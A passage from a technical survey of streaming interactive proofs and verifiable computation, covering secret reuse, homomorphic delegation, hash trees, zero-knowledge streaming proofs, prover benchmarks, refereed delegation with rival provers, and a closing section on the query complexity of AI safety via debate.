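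A rejected answer also uses up a copy, so a hostile company can exhaust the supply of secrets by sending gibberish. An honest prover always convinces the verifier in these protocols, so a rejection shows that the company's reply was faulty, but the retailer does not learn the right answer.

If the retailer repeats a rejected question with the same secret and the same line, the prover learns nothing new from the line but can use the earlier rejection. In the example, the secret point could be at any of ten positions on the line, and a false polynomial can agree with the true one at two of them. After a rejection, the prover rules out those two and tries a polynomial that agrees at two others. The verifier accepts a false count by the fifth attempt at the latest. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$ and polynomials of degree 20, the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is only about one in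 100 billion. Rejections can reveal much more when the messages are encrypted, because the prover can then choose which fact about the secret they depend on.

### Streaming delegation

If the prover cannot break cryptography, the verifier can hide its secret point and use it again. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets anyone compute on encrypted data without being able to read the data or the result. The verifier could encrypt its line, and the prover could compute the polynomial on that line and return the encrypted result. Because the prover would never see the lines, it could not find the secret point by intersecting two of them.

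Chung, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Memory Delegation*, explain why this may not be enough. The company usually finds out whether the verifier accepted. It could prepare an encrypted reply that is honest if a certain bit of the hidden line is 0 and nonsense if it is 1, so that the verifier's decision reveals the bit. The line through a given question and the secret point is always the same, so if the verifier repeats the question, the company can learn another bit each time. Chung and colleagues report that bit-by-bit attacks recover the entire secret in two earlier delegation schemes based on this kind of encryption.

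In their solution, the verifier sends an encrypted plane instead of a line. Many planes contain both the question and the secret point, and the verifier picks one at random each time. A verdict gives the company at most one bit of information about a plane that the verifier will not use again. Chung and colleagues prove that the plane still looks almost random to the company, and that a random point on such a plane is almost as hard to guess as a random point in the whole space.

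To check a computation, the two parties run the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum protocol with new random choices for each question. This leaves a claim about the data's extension at a new random point, where the verifier has no stored value. The verifier uses the encrypted plane to check this claim against the one value it stored. The parties can send everything together, so each question takes two messages.

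This covers every problem in NC, and the verifier's work per item is polylogarithmic in the maximum length of the stream. A four-message version covers every polynomial-time computation. The retailer can keep asking questions using the same short summary, but it must assume that no attacker with resources polynomial in the stream's length can break the encryption, whereas a streaming interactive proof is sound against any prover. The scheme was also far from practical when it was new. In 2011, Cormode and colleagues described the cryptographic alternatives to their own protocols as impractical.

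### Hash trees that the verifier can update alone

A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, like the one in Kilian's construction, needs no secrets. Its leaves are the data items, and each other node is a hash of its two children. For four items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is $H(H(a,b), H(c,d))$. A customer who stores only the root can check a claim about $c$ if the company also sends $d$ and $H(a,b)$. Here too, the company can cheat only by finding two different inputs with the same hash, so the root can be public and reused for any number of questions.

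Chung and colleagues use such a tree for *memory delegation*, in which a customer hands the cloud data it already has, such as all its emails, and keeps the root of a hash tree over the data's extension. *Delegating RAM Computations* (Kalai and Paneth, 2015) improved on this with a model of computation in which the cloud's work need not grow with the size of the stored data.

A streaming verifier has trouble keeping the root up to date. To change $c$, it needs $d$ and $H(a,b)$, which it has not stored. It could ask the company for them and check them against the old root, but it would have to do this for every update. *Streaming Authenticated Data Structures*, by Papamanthou, Shi and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who wants to audit an internet provider's record of its traffic. Exchanging messages about every packet would take far too much communication.

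Their solution is a hash function that the verifier can update by addition:

$$h(x, y) = Lx + Ry \bmod q ,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are public random matrices and $x$ and $y$ are vectors of small whole numbers. The sub-vector protocol used a similar rule, $v_L + r_j v_R$, to combine two nodes. There the multiplier had to be secret. Here everyone knows the matrices, but finding a collision between vectors with small entries would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

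The output of $h$ has entries too large for the next hash, so the scheme first writes each entry in binary, which makes the entries small again. The root's label is then a sum with one term for each item in the stream. If the items are 3, 4, 6 and 7, the verifier adds four vectors, and it can compute each one from the item and the public matrices alone.

The company can answer questions about single items, ranges and neighbouring values in time $O(\log M \log n)$, where $n$ here is the length of the stream and $M$ is the number of possible items. In the earlier streaming protocols, its work grew linearly with the length of the stream, even for a simple lookup. However, *Streaming authenticated data structures*, a later paper with the same main title, calls the lattice scheme impractical to implement and proposes a more general construction that does not depend on this hash function.

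### Signing each item

If the retailer may send the company a short message with every item, INDEX has a much simpler solution. Thaler describes it as the trivial protocol for *verifiable data streaming*, a model that Schröder and Schröder introduced. Whenever an entry $x_j$ arrives, the retailer sends the company a digital signature of the pair $(j, x_j)$. When the retailer later asks for entry $i$, the company returns $x_i$ with the signature of $(i, x_i)$.

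For the twelve bits 101 001 110 010 from the INDEX example, the verifier signs $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and so on. If it then asks for bit 8, the company returns 1 and the signature of $(8, 1)$. To claim that the bit is 0, the company would need a signature of $(8, 0)$, which the verifier never produced. It cannot use the signature of $(2, 0)$, because that pair is for position 2. The verifier stores only its keys and a counter. Anyone who knows the public key can check the answers, and nobody has to keep track of how many questions the company has answered.

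The scheme fails if an entry can change. Suppose the verifier changes bit 8 to 0 and signs $(8, 0)$. The company still has the signature of $(8, 1)$, which remains valid, so it can return either value. Adding version numbers to the signatures does not solve this, because the verifier would have to remember the latest version of every entry.

The blue-jeans count changes with every sale, and the retailer cannot sign a new total because it does not know the old one. It could sign each sale as a separate numbered record, but the company could then leave out some of the blue-jeans records when asked for all of them.

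In *Nearly Optimal Verifiable Data Streaming*, Krupp, Schröder and colleagues give two schemes that allow updates. One keeps the signatures and adds a *cryptographic accumulator*, a short value that represents the set of all cancelled signatures. The company must prove that the signature it returns is not in this set. The proof has constant size, but the company's work for each query grows with the number of past updates.

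The other scheme by Krupp and colleagues uses a hash tree whose root is the public key. The client knows a secret that lets it attach new items without changing the root. Proof size and the company's work are both logarithmic in the number of items. In both schemes, appending an item takes a single message and leaves the public key unchanged. Updating an item, however, produces a new public key that invalidates the old value, so anyone checking answers has to learn the new key.

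The methods differ in what they assume and who can use them:

| Method | Assumption about the prover | What the verifier can reuse | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent secret points | None | Nothing: each question uses up one point | Only the verifier |
| Streaming delegation | Cannot break fully homomorphic encryption | One secret summary, for any efficient computation | Only the verifier |
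| Lattice hash tree | Cannot solve a certain lattice problem | One public root, for lookups and ranges | Anyone with the current root |
| Signed items | Cannot forge signatures | One key pair, for entries that never change | Anyone with the public key |
| Verifiable data streaming with updates | Cannot solve certain Diffie-Hellman problems | The client's keys, for lookups | Anyone with the latest public key |

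### Hiding the data from someone who has read it

All these methods protect the verifier. The company may also want to limit what the verifier learns, for instance if it charges for each answer. The polynomial evaluation protocol can reveal more than the answer requested. A dishonest customer could ask for the count of product 10 and send the line $y = 1 - x$, which contains both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An honest company replies with $4x^2 - 3x + 2$, which equals 3 at $x = 1$ and 2 at $x = 0$, so the customer learns the counts of two products after paying for one.

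A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the verifier that an answer is correct without revealing anything else. *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such proofs for data streams. In ordinary cryptography, the verifier has the whole input but too little time to compute certain facts about it. A streaming verifier may have unlimited time, but it can store only a small part of the input. The proof must therefore avoid revealing the input itself, even though the verifier has already read it once.

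The formal definition uses a *simulator*, an algorithm that is given the answer, reads the stream once and has roughly as much memory as the verifier. It must imitate the prover so well that a streaming algorithm with polynomially more memory can distinguish the two only with an advantage that tends to zero as the data grows. If such a simulator exists, the verifier could have produced the conversation itself, so it learns nothing from the conversation except the answer.

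The main construction modifies the polynomial evaluation protocol in two ways. First, the prover *commits* to its polynomial instead of sending it openly. To commit to the number 3 modulo 11, the prover might send the random numbers 4, 9, 2, 7, 0, 5, then announce position 4 and the correction 7. The committed number is $7 + 7 = 14$, which leaves remainder 3. A real string is much longer than the verifier's memory, so when the verifier learns the position, it almost certainly no longer has the number stored. This is another instance of the INDEX problem, where a verifier with $s$ bits of memory can correctly guess a requested bit of a random $n$-bit string with probability at most $1/2 + O(\sqrt{s/n})$.

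To open the commitment, the two parties look up the forgotten number with the polynomial evaluation protocol. This reveals other information about the string, but the string is random and unrelated to the data. The prover commits to just enough values to determine the polynomial, then opens the combination that gives the polynomial's value at the verifier's secret position. It therefore cannot commit to values that do not lie on a low-degree polynomial.

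The dishonest customer could still claim that $(0, 1)$ was its secret point and have the prover open the value there. To prevent this, the prover sends a list of all possible points in random order before the stream begins, and the verifier notes the place of its secret point. Later, the prover opens the commitment only if the verifier first names its point and the point's place in the list. A verifier with $s$ bits of memory can remember the places of at most about $s$ points, and it has to choose them before it sees the data. It could have computed the extension at those points itself while reading the stream, so it learns nothing new from the opened value.

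The complete protocol for looking up an entry runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the list of points, and the verifier notes the place of its secret point.
2. Both read the stream, and the verifier computes the extension's value at its secret point.
3. The verifier sends the line through the question and its secret point.
4. The prover sends the answer openly and commits to the rest of the polynomial.
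5. The verifier reveals its secret point and the point's place in the list. The prover can no longer use this to cheat, because it has already committed.
6. The prover opens the value at that point, and the verifier compares it with its stored value.

Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version of the sum-check protocol, which takes only a few more rounds than the original. Together, the two protocols cover frequency moments, inner products, ranges and medians. The verifier uses polylogarithmic memory, and the communication after the stream grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Soundness and privacy both hold without cryptographic assumptions, whereas commitments that hide a message from a time-limited party require one-way functions.

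The main drawback is the length of the initial list of points, about $n^{1 + \delta}$ bits, where $\delta$ can be any positive constant. The retailer would have to read more than the full list of counts before its first sale, although it can reuse the points for several questions and streams. The prover can omit the list of points if it can trust the verifier to follow the protocol. Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues consider shortening this list to below $n$ bits a major step towards practical use. They also leave open whether every streaming interactive proof has a zero-knowledge version.

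No direct extension of their work seems to have appeared, and research on practical proof systems has had other priorities. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) describes the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum protocol as a foundation for today's zero-knowledge SNARKs, so these systems share much of their algebra with streaming proofs. But in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025), for example, the prover rather than the verifier uses streaming to save memory. The paper's privacy guarantee is the usual computational one, which protects against an observer with limited time rather than limited memory.

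## Measured running times and proof sizes

For verification, the retailer uses a little memory and does some extra work during the upload, and the company produces the proof. In experiments from 2011 and 2012, the retailer's memory use and extra work were small for every protocol, but the speed of the company's prover varied by a factor of about 100,000. The timings come from computers of that period, so their ratios are more informative today than the times themselves.

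### One message against many rounds

Cormode and colleagues wrote programs for both parties in C++ and ran them on one core of a machine with AMD Opteron processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. Their synthetic streams gave each item a random count between 0 and 1,000. All arithmetic was modulo $2^{61} - 1$, which keeps the probability of accepting a false answer at about $10^{-16}$. They computed $F_2$ with the one-message scheme on a square grid and with the multi-round sum-check:

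| | One message | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's speed during the stream | 35 million updates per second | 21 million updates per second |
| Verifier's time to check the proof | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |
| Prover's time for about 4 million items | Minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Increase in prover's time when the data doubles | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| Memory and proof size for about a billion items | Under 1 megabyte each | Under 1 kilobyte each |

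The one-message verifier is somewhat faster because it has room for lookup tables, while the other verifier recomputes some values. The provers differ far more in speed. The one-message prover handled about 40,000 updates per second on a million items but only 10,000 per second on 17 million, so the proof for the larger input took nearly half an hour.

Cormode and colleagues also tested the sub-vector protocol by asking for 1,000 consecutive counts. Both parties ran about as fast as in the multi-round protocol for $F_2$, and the proof added less than a kilobyte to the answer. In all the experiments, the verifier accepted every honest proof and rejected every proof that the researchers altered or computed from a slightly different stream. The theorems predict this, so these tests mainly check the code.

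Cormode and colleagues estimated that the multi-round prover would need 200 minutes for a terabyte of IPv6 addresses (about 60 billion). Reading that much data from disk took about as long at the time.

### Making one-message proofs practical

The one-message prover became much faster in 2012, when Thaler, Cormode and Mitzenmacher rewrote it to use the fast Fourier transform. The prime $2^{61} - 1$ suits this method because $2^{61} - 2$ has many small factors, so the prover can split a long transform into short ones. This prime also makes arithmetic faster, since a computer can find remainders with a few shifts and additions instead of a division. The new prover handled 350,000 to 750,000 items per second, even on streams of billions of items, while the old one had failed on streams longer than about 40 million.

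They also tested a one-message scheme for multiplying a matrix by a vector. In its simplest form, the prover sends only the answer. The verifier picks a secret number $\alpha$ and stores, for each column, the sum of its entries weighted by powers of $\alpha$. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the vector is (5, 6) and $\alpha = 10$. The weights are 1 and 10, so the verifier stores $1 + 30 = 31$ and $2 + 40 = 42$. When the prover claims that the product is (17, 39), the verifier checks that $17 + 390$ equals $5 \cdot 31 + 6 \cdot 42$, and both are 407.

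For a 763-megabyte matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the verifier stored 78 kilobytes. The prover took 1.6 seconds and the verifier took 4.3 seconds. A version that used a tenth of the verifier memory required a 1.5-megabyte proof, which took the prover 61.5 seconds to produce.

### A prover for general circuits

The Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum protocol covers many more problems, but the original theorem bounded the prover's time only by a polynomial in the circuit size $S$. A prover that follows the formula directly must add up a term for every combination of a gate and two possible inputs. For layers of 1,000 gates, that is a billion terms for a single message.

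Almost all of these terms are zero at first, because each gate has only one pair of inputs. Thaler and his co-authors showed that this remains true after the verifier replaces some of the binary digits with random numbers, if the polynomial describing the wiring has degree at most 1 in each variable, because each gate then still contributes to exactly one term. The prover can compute a message in one pass over two neighbouring layers, and it takes on the order of $S \log S$ steps to produce the whole proof.

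They tested this prover on inputs of $2^{17}$ items, about 131,000:

| Problem | Gates | Prover's time | Rounds | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_2$ | 0.2 million | 6.5 seconds | 118 | 2.5 kilobytes |
| Distinct items | 8.2 million | 433 seconds | 1,310 | 51 kilobytes |
| Pattern matching with wildcards | 9.6 million | 482 seconds | 1,513 | 56 kilobytes |

The verifier needed about a hundredth of a second in each case. These circuits include special gates, such as one that raises a number to the eighth power and one that adds any number of inputs. With only ordinary addition and multiplication gates, counting distinct items took 553 seconds and 3,730 rounds.

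The circuit for distinct items is large because it has to turn every nonzero count into 1. It does this by raising each count to the power $p - 1$, which gives 1 for every nonzero number modulo a prime $p$. With ordinary gates, this takes about 120 multiplications per item.

Many everyday programs would need even larger circuits. Thaler and his co-authors knew of no small arithmetic circuit that tests whether one number is greater than another. A circuit that works on individual bits can compare numbers, but it needs about 32 layers just to add two 32-bit numbers, which can mean thousands of rounds.

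A specialised protocol for counting distinct items avoids the large power. It starts from a table of 0s and 1s that records which item arrived at each moment. It then merges the moments in pairs with the formula $a + b - ab$, which gives 1 if either entry is 1. Repeated merging would produce polynomials of very high degree, so the protocol replaces squares such as $X^2$ with $X$. This keeps the values at 0 and 1 the same but requires extra rounds.

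The measured speeds of the provers on one core were:

| Problem and protocol | Items per second | Time for a million items |
|---|---|---|
| $F_2$, many rounds | 20 million | 0.05 seconds |
| $F_2$, one message with fast Fourier transform | 350,000 to 750,000 | 1 to 3 seconds |
| $F_2$, original one-message prover | 40,000 | 25 seconds |
| $F_2$, general circuit | 20,000 | 50 seconds |
| Distinct items, specialised | 8,000 to 17,000 | 1 to 2 minutes |
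| Distinct items, general circuit | 200 to 300 | 55 to 85 minutes |

The last column follows from the speeds. The original one-message prover slows down as the data grows, so its figures apply only to inputs of about a million items.

### The cost of proving over just computing

The verifier processed around 20 million items per second or more in nearly all these protocols. The slowest was the specialised protocol for distinct items, at 3 to 5 million. For simple totals, the verifier saves memory rather than time. Thaler and his co-authors found that checking a total takes about as long as computing it directly, if the data fit into fast memory. The verifier saves time only on harder computations, or when it can reuse one summary for several questions. One-message schemes allow this reuse because the verifier sends the prover nothing, so the summary stays secret as long as the prover does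 not learn which proofs the verifier accepted.

Whether a protocol is usable therefore depends mostly on how much longer the prover takes than a program that only computes the answer. For the many-round $F_2$ protocol, the extra time must have been small, since the prover ran about as fast as the verifier. For general circuits, it was very large. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* reports that the 2012 program took 3.11 hours to prove the product of two 400 × 400 matrices. The verifier took 0.12 seconds, about 1/90,000 as long.

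By running it in parallel on eight cores, Thaler and his co-authors made the one-message prover for $F_2$ more than seven times faster. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* reports that a graphics processor made the general prover 40 to 120 times faster and the one-message prover 20 to 50 times faster. The general prover still took 100 to 500 times as long as an ordinary sequential program that produced no proof, and the one-message prover took 10 to 100 times as long.

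The general prover also needs a lot of memory, because it must store the value of every gate. An implementation that loaded only two layers at a time onto the graphics card could count distinct items in inputs of over 2 million entries. For matrix products, it could handle only 128 × 128 matrices, or 256 × 256 on a card with six gigabytes of memory.

### Faster and smaller provers since 2012

Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) removed logarithmic factors from the prover's work and gave a specialised protocol for matrix multiplication whose prover is as efficient as possible, up to constant factors. In *Streaming Verification of Outsourced Computation*, Cormode, Chakrabarti and colleagues list such improvements and describe the protocols as seemingly practical, but ask whether they are compelling and which problems need them most.

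Recent work has also reduced the prover's memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* claims that a prover for a computation of $T$ steps needs memory of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to smaller terms, where a standard prover stores all $T$ steps. For a trillion steps, this reduces memory by a factor of roughly a million. The running time stays comparable up to polylogarithmic factors, but the paper compares growth rates rather than seconds.

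In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the prover saves memory by rerunning the computation in every round instead of storing a record of it. The prover computes each message in one pass over the regenerated record, a method the paper takes from the 2012 streaming prover. The prover then needs about as much memory as the computation itself, plus a term set by the protocol's parameters.

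The same paper reports a faster prover than that of Flock, a system for short non-interactive proofs. The new prover is faster partly because it needs no hash function and leaves part of its Fourier transforms unfinished until the verifier asks for the results.

A prover's speedup over another prover does not measure how much slower proving is than plain computing. No measurement of that slowdown from 2025 or 2026 seems comparable with those from 2012, in which proving was 100 to 500 times slower. The overhead has presumably fallen, but it is unclear by how much.

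### Clustering and other data analysis

In *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis*, Daruki, Thaler and Venkatasubramanian designed protocols for problems harder than counting. They proved bounds on the verifier's memory and the amount of communication, but reported no implementation or timings.

One of these problems is finding the smallest ball that contains all the points in a stream. No streaming algorithm with memory polynomial in the dimension $d$ can approximate its radius to within 20% without a prover. With a prover, the verifier needs only three messages. The prover names the ball and at most $d + 2$ points on its surface that no smaller ball could contain. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), it names the circle with centre (2, 0) and radius 2 and the points (0, 0) and (4, 0). The verifier uses the polynomial evaluation protocol to check that the named points occurred in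 the stream and that the ball contains every point. It rounds the centre to a grid and checks a slightly larger ball, so it confirms the radius only up to a small rounding error.

A similar argument works for clustering, where the task is to choose $k$ centres so that every point is close to one of them. The prover shows that $k$ centres with radius $r$ are enough and names $k + 1$ points that are all at least $r$ apart. With only $k$ centres, two of these points must share a centre, so no solution can have a radius below $r/2$, and the prover's radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

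The paper also gives a three-message protocol for the *width* of a point set, the smallest distance between two parallel planes that enclose it. The prover names two planes and $d + 1$ points that lie on them. As described, this check is not sufficient. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) fits between the lines $x = 0$ and $x = 4$, and all three corners lie on these lines. The verifier would accept a width of 4, although the true width is 2.4, the distance from (0, 0) to the longest side.

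Finding the exact best clustering has no such short certificate. The prover instead shows that every cheaper solution misses at least one point, using a sum over all cheaper solutions. The same method works for *$k$-slabs*, where $k$ pairs of parallel planes must enclose all the points, and for $k = 1$ it gives the width correctly. On a grid with $m$ positions along each axis, the costs for $n$ points are, up to constant factors:

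| Problem | Rounds | Communication (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosing ball | 3 messages | $d^2 \log^2 m$ |
| Best $k$ centres | $kd \log m \log n$ | $kd \log m \log^2 n$ |
| Best $k$ slabs | $kd^2 \log m \log n$ | $kd^2 \log m \log^2 n$ |

In each of these protocols, the verifier's memory is no larger than the communication. For two slabs in three dimensions, with a million points and 1,000 grid positions along each axis, the communication would be about 9 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. But there are about $10^{90}$ candidate solutions, and the circuit in the proof has about as many gates, so a prover that worked through it gate by gate would never finish.

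## Two rival provers instead of one

For general computations, the provers in the previous section spent far more time on their proofs than on the answers. The retailer can avoid most of this extra work by uploading its sales to two independent companies. Both compute the answer with an ordinary program, and if they report the same number, the retailer accepts it. If the numbers differ, the retailer has to find out which company is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how to do this without repeating the computation if at least one company is honest. In this method, called *refereed delegation of computation*, the retailer acts as the referee.

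### Halving a disagreement

The *state* of a computation is everything that determines what happens next, including the contents of the memory and the current position in the program. Two companies that run the same program on the same data start in the same state. If they end in different states, there must be a step at which their states first diverge.

Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps, and the companies' states differ from step 701 onwards. The referee repeatedly asks both for their state halfway between the latest point where they agreed and the earliest point where they disagreed:

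| Halving | State after step | Do the companies agree? | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Yes | 700 to 704 |
| 9 | 702 | No | 700 to 702 |
| 10 | 701 | No | 700 to 701 |

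The referee then carries out step 701 itself and sees which company did it correctly. A computation of a trillion steps would take 40 halvings.

A state may fill gigabytes, so each company sends only the root of a hash tree over its memory. For the last check, a company reveals the few memory cells that step 701 uses, along with the hashes on their paths to the root. The referee compares these with the last root both companies agreed on, performs the step, and computes the new root. Between questions, it stores two step numbers, the last agreed root and the two conflicting roots. With 32-byte hashes, this takes a little over 100 bytes. When the memory has a billion cells, the path needed to check a step takes about another kilobyte.

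A dishonest company may invent its intermediate states, or return to the correct state for a while before diverging again. The search might then miss the first false step, but it still ends at a step that the honest company did correctly and the dishonest one did not.

In *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), each company puts all its states into one hash tree before the referee asks any questions. The referee then follows the leftmost branch on which the two trees differ to find the first point of disagreement. For $T$ steps and $S$ memory cells, the referee's time and memory are both of order $\log S + \log T$. Each step changes only one path in the tree, so the companies' work grows by a factor of order $\log S$ compared with just running the program.

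The method also works on ordinary programs without converting them to arithmetic circuits. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs. It has to start again whenever the data changes, such as when a retailer adds each day's sales. *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, solves this by breaking a computation into function calls whose results the servers can reuse. They tested it on the Bitcoin transaction log, which was then 14 gigabytes. A server needed about 365 gigabytes for its hash trees, but could answer 4,000 queries per second.

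### Trusting one company, or paying both

If both companies report the same false answer, the referee accepts it. A single-prover protocol protects the retailer even when the only company cheats, whereas refereed delegation needs at least one honest company, though not an honest majority. With ten companies, the referee can settle their disagreements pair by pair and drop every company it catches, so one honest company can defeat nine that conspire. Van den Hooff and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume one company is honest when a customer picks operators it believes to be honest and worries mainly about break-ins.

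The halving protocol also assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a one-round protocol without this assumption for problems in NC with regular circuits. All one-round protocols with a single server known at the time relied on cryptography.

Kong and colleagues replace the honest company with two that care only about profit. Suppose the computation costs a company 100, and answering the referee's questions costs at most 10. The referee pays each company 120 if their reports match. If the reports differ, it pays 260 to a company that wins the dispute and nothing to one that loses.

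If both do the work, each earns a profit of 20. They could agree to submit the same invented result and earn 120 each without doing the work. But then either company could secretly do the computation, win the dispute and make a profit of at least 150. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, both companies compute honestly in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The theorem holds even if the companies talk to each other freely, but it fails if they can make binding agreements to share the payments afterwards.

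### When the companies disagree about the data

So far, the companies have started from the same data. A dishonest company could change one sale from 1 pair of jeans to 50 and then run the program correctly. Every step follows from the altered data, so the search leads back to the initial state and ends at a single sale record. Kong and colleagues have the verifier check this record herself, which is easy if she still has the input. The client in VerSum also knows the input, whereas the retailer has discarded its records.

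If the retailer had kept nothing at all, it could not settle the dispute. One company would say 1 and the other 50, and each would behave exactly like an honest company whose customer had sold that number. But the retailer can prepare for such a dispute with one of the lookup protocols from earlier sections:

1. During the upload, it numbers the records and tracks the low-degree extension of the list at a secret point.
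2. If the companies' roots for the initial state differ, it follows the branches on which their trees differ down to a single record. For a million records this takes 20 comparisons.
3. It looks up that record with one of the companies, using the polynomial evaluation protocol. If the answer passes the check, it settles the dispute. If it fails, that company is dishonest, and the other company's version is correct.

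This combination is deduced from two separate lines of research, and none of the refereed delegation papers above states it as a theorem. The retailer needs no more memory than it does for a single lookup, which is 168 bytes for a million records.

With a single prover, every question used up a secret point. Here one point is enough for any number of questions, because the retailer reveals nothing about it until the companies disagree about the data. After that dispute, the retailer knows which company is dishonest and can rely on the other. With $k$ companies it needs at most $k - 1$ points, one for each company it might have to expose. Both bounds assume that the honest company stays honest.

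If records never change after they arrive, the retailer can also compute the root of their hash tree during the upload. For four records $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, it computes $H(a,b)$, discards $a$ and $b$, computes $H(c,d)$, and then hashes the two results together. It never needs to hold more than about $\log_2 n$ hashes at once, or some 640 bytes for a million records. The root determines the correct initial state, so the retailer can immediately reject a company that starts from any other. The low-degree extension works for both fixed records and running totals, but the hash tree doesn't work for running totals because updating an old entry requires hashes that the retailer no longer has.

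### Comparing two models with one experiment

A referee can also use rival provers to make fewer measurements. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, describe a researcher who wants to know which of two machine-learning models better predicts how proteins interact. She can test any prediction, but each test requires making and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope. Two provers offer to help, and one of them is honest.

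In the simplest protocol, the researcher draws random inputs and sends them to both provers. For each input, each prover reports what the two models predict and what the true answer is. If the reports differ, she checks one disputed value herself and uses the report of the prover who was right about it. She does at most one experiment, however many inputs she draws.

Random inputs are of little use if the models almost always agree. Suppose each input has 30 bits, giving about a billion possible inputs, and the models disagree on only 100 of them. A random sample of a million inputs would probably contain none of these. The researcher needs random samples from the *disagreement set*, but she cannot trust a prover to choose them at random.

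Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol for certified sampling, which picks a random position in the disagreement set and has the provers name the item there. To check that an item is, say, the 37th, the researcher has to know that 36 others come before it, so the sampling protocol relies on another protocol for certifying sums. Halving can also settle a dispute about such a sum, because provers who disagree about a total must disagree about the total for at least one half of the list.

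Their main theorem concerns inputs of $d$ bits, all equally likely, where a model's loss is the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the researcher picks a model whose loss is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the better one, except with a small constant probability. She makes one query to the ground truth and exchanges

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d)$$

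bits with the provers. The term $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the number of samples. If the models make yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is right on each input in the disagreement set. A model with 10% more errors than its rival is wrong on at least 52.4% of that set, and distinguishing 52.4% from 50% takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

For other distributions and other ways of measuring loss, the factor rises to $3 + \varepsilon$, and the researcher may have to use her single query on one of the models or on the distribution rather than on the ground truth. With only one prover, she would have to check almost every possible input herself to get a comparable guarantee.

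The provers' work is the main obstacle. Unless they already know a lot about the models, they may have to examine all $2^d$ inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that if problems such as 3SAT take exponential time, no general protocol can avoid exponential work, even if the provers can read the models' code. The researcher must also be able to choose her experiment. If she has only randomly drawn examples with known answers, she needs at least about $1/\eta$ of them to guarantee a loss within $\eta$ of the better model's.

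### How few bits a judge needs to read

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate* in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function $f$, or $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The judge can choose each bit based on the previous ones, and the length of the transcript does not count toward the total.

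Their main technique is *cross-examination*. Suppose the question is whether the list 1, 0, 1, 1 contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit can answer this with three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The correct outputs are 1 for the first pair, 0 for the second pair and 1 at the top, so the answer is yes. Alice argues that the answer is no. She has to write down an output for every gate, and she claims 1, 1 and 0. Bob points to the gate for the second pair. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which are both 1. The output should have been 0, so Alice loses.

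For a circuit with $s$ gates, the pointer takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and hence

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \leq \log_2 s + 3 .$$

For a list of $2^{20}$ bits, the judge can check whether the number of 1s is odd by reading 23 bits.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the functions with debate query complexity of order $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length. Such a computation may take exponentially many steps, but the debaters can repeatedly halve it, as in refereed delegation, until a polynomial-time judge has only one step to check. The debaters then use cross-examination on that judge's computation, so the final judge reads only order $\log n$ bits.

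Conversely, a judge that reads $a \log_2 n$ bits, choosing each position based on the bits it has already read, can reach at most about $n^a$ different positions across all possible debates. The debaters can omit the rounds that the judge never reads, and the advice is a table of polynomial size that describes the judge's whole procedure.

The same count gives a lower bound. If the answer can depend on every one of the $n$ input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge that tosses coins and has an error of at most 1/3 still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ queries. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit but have different answers, and construct one transcript that fits both. A judge that does not read the bit is wrong about one of the two inputs.

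Even a slightly higher lower bound would be a breakthrough. A proof that some problem in NP needs $\log_2 n + 6$ queries would show that any circuit for it needs at least $8n$ gates, while the best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about $5n$.

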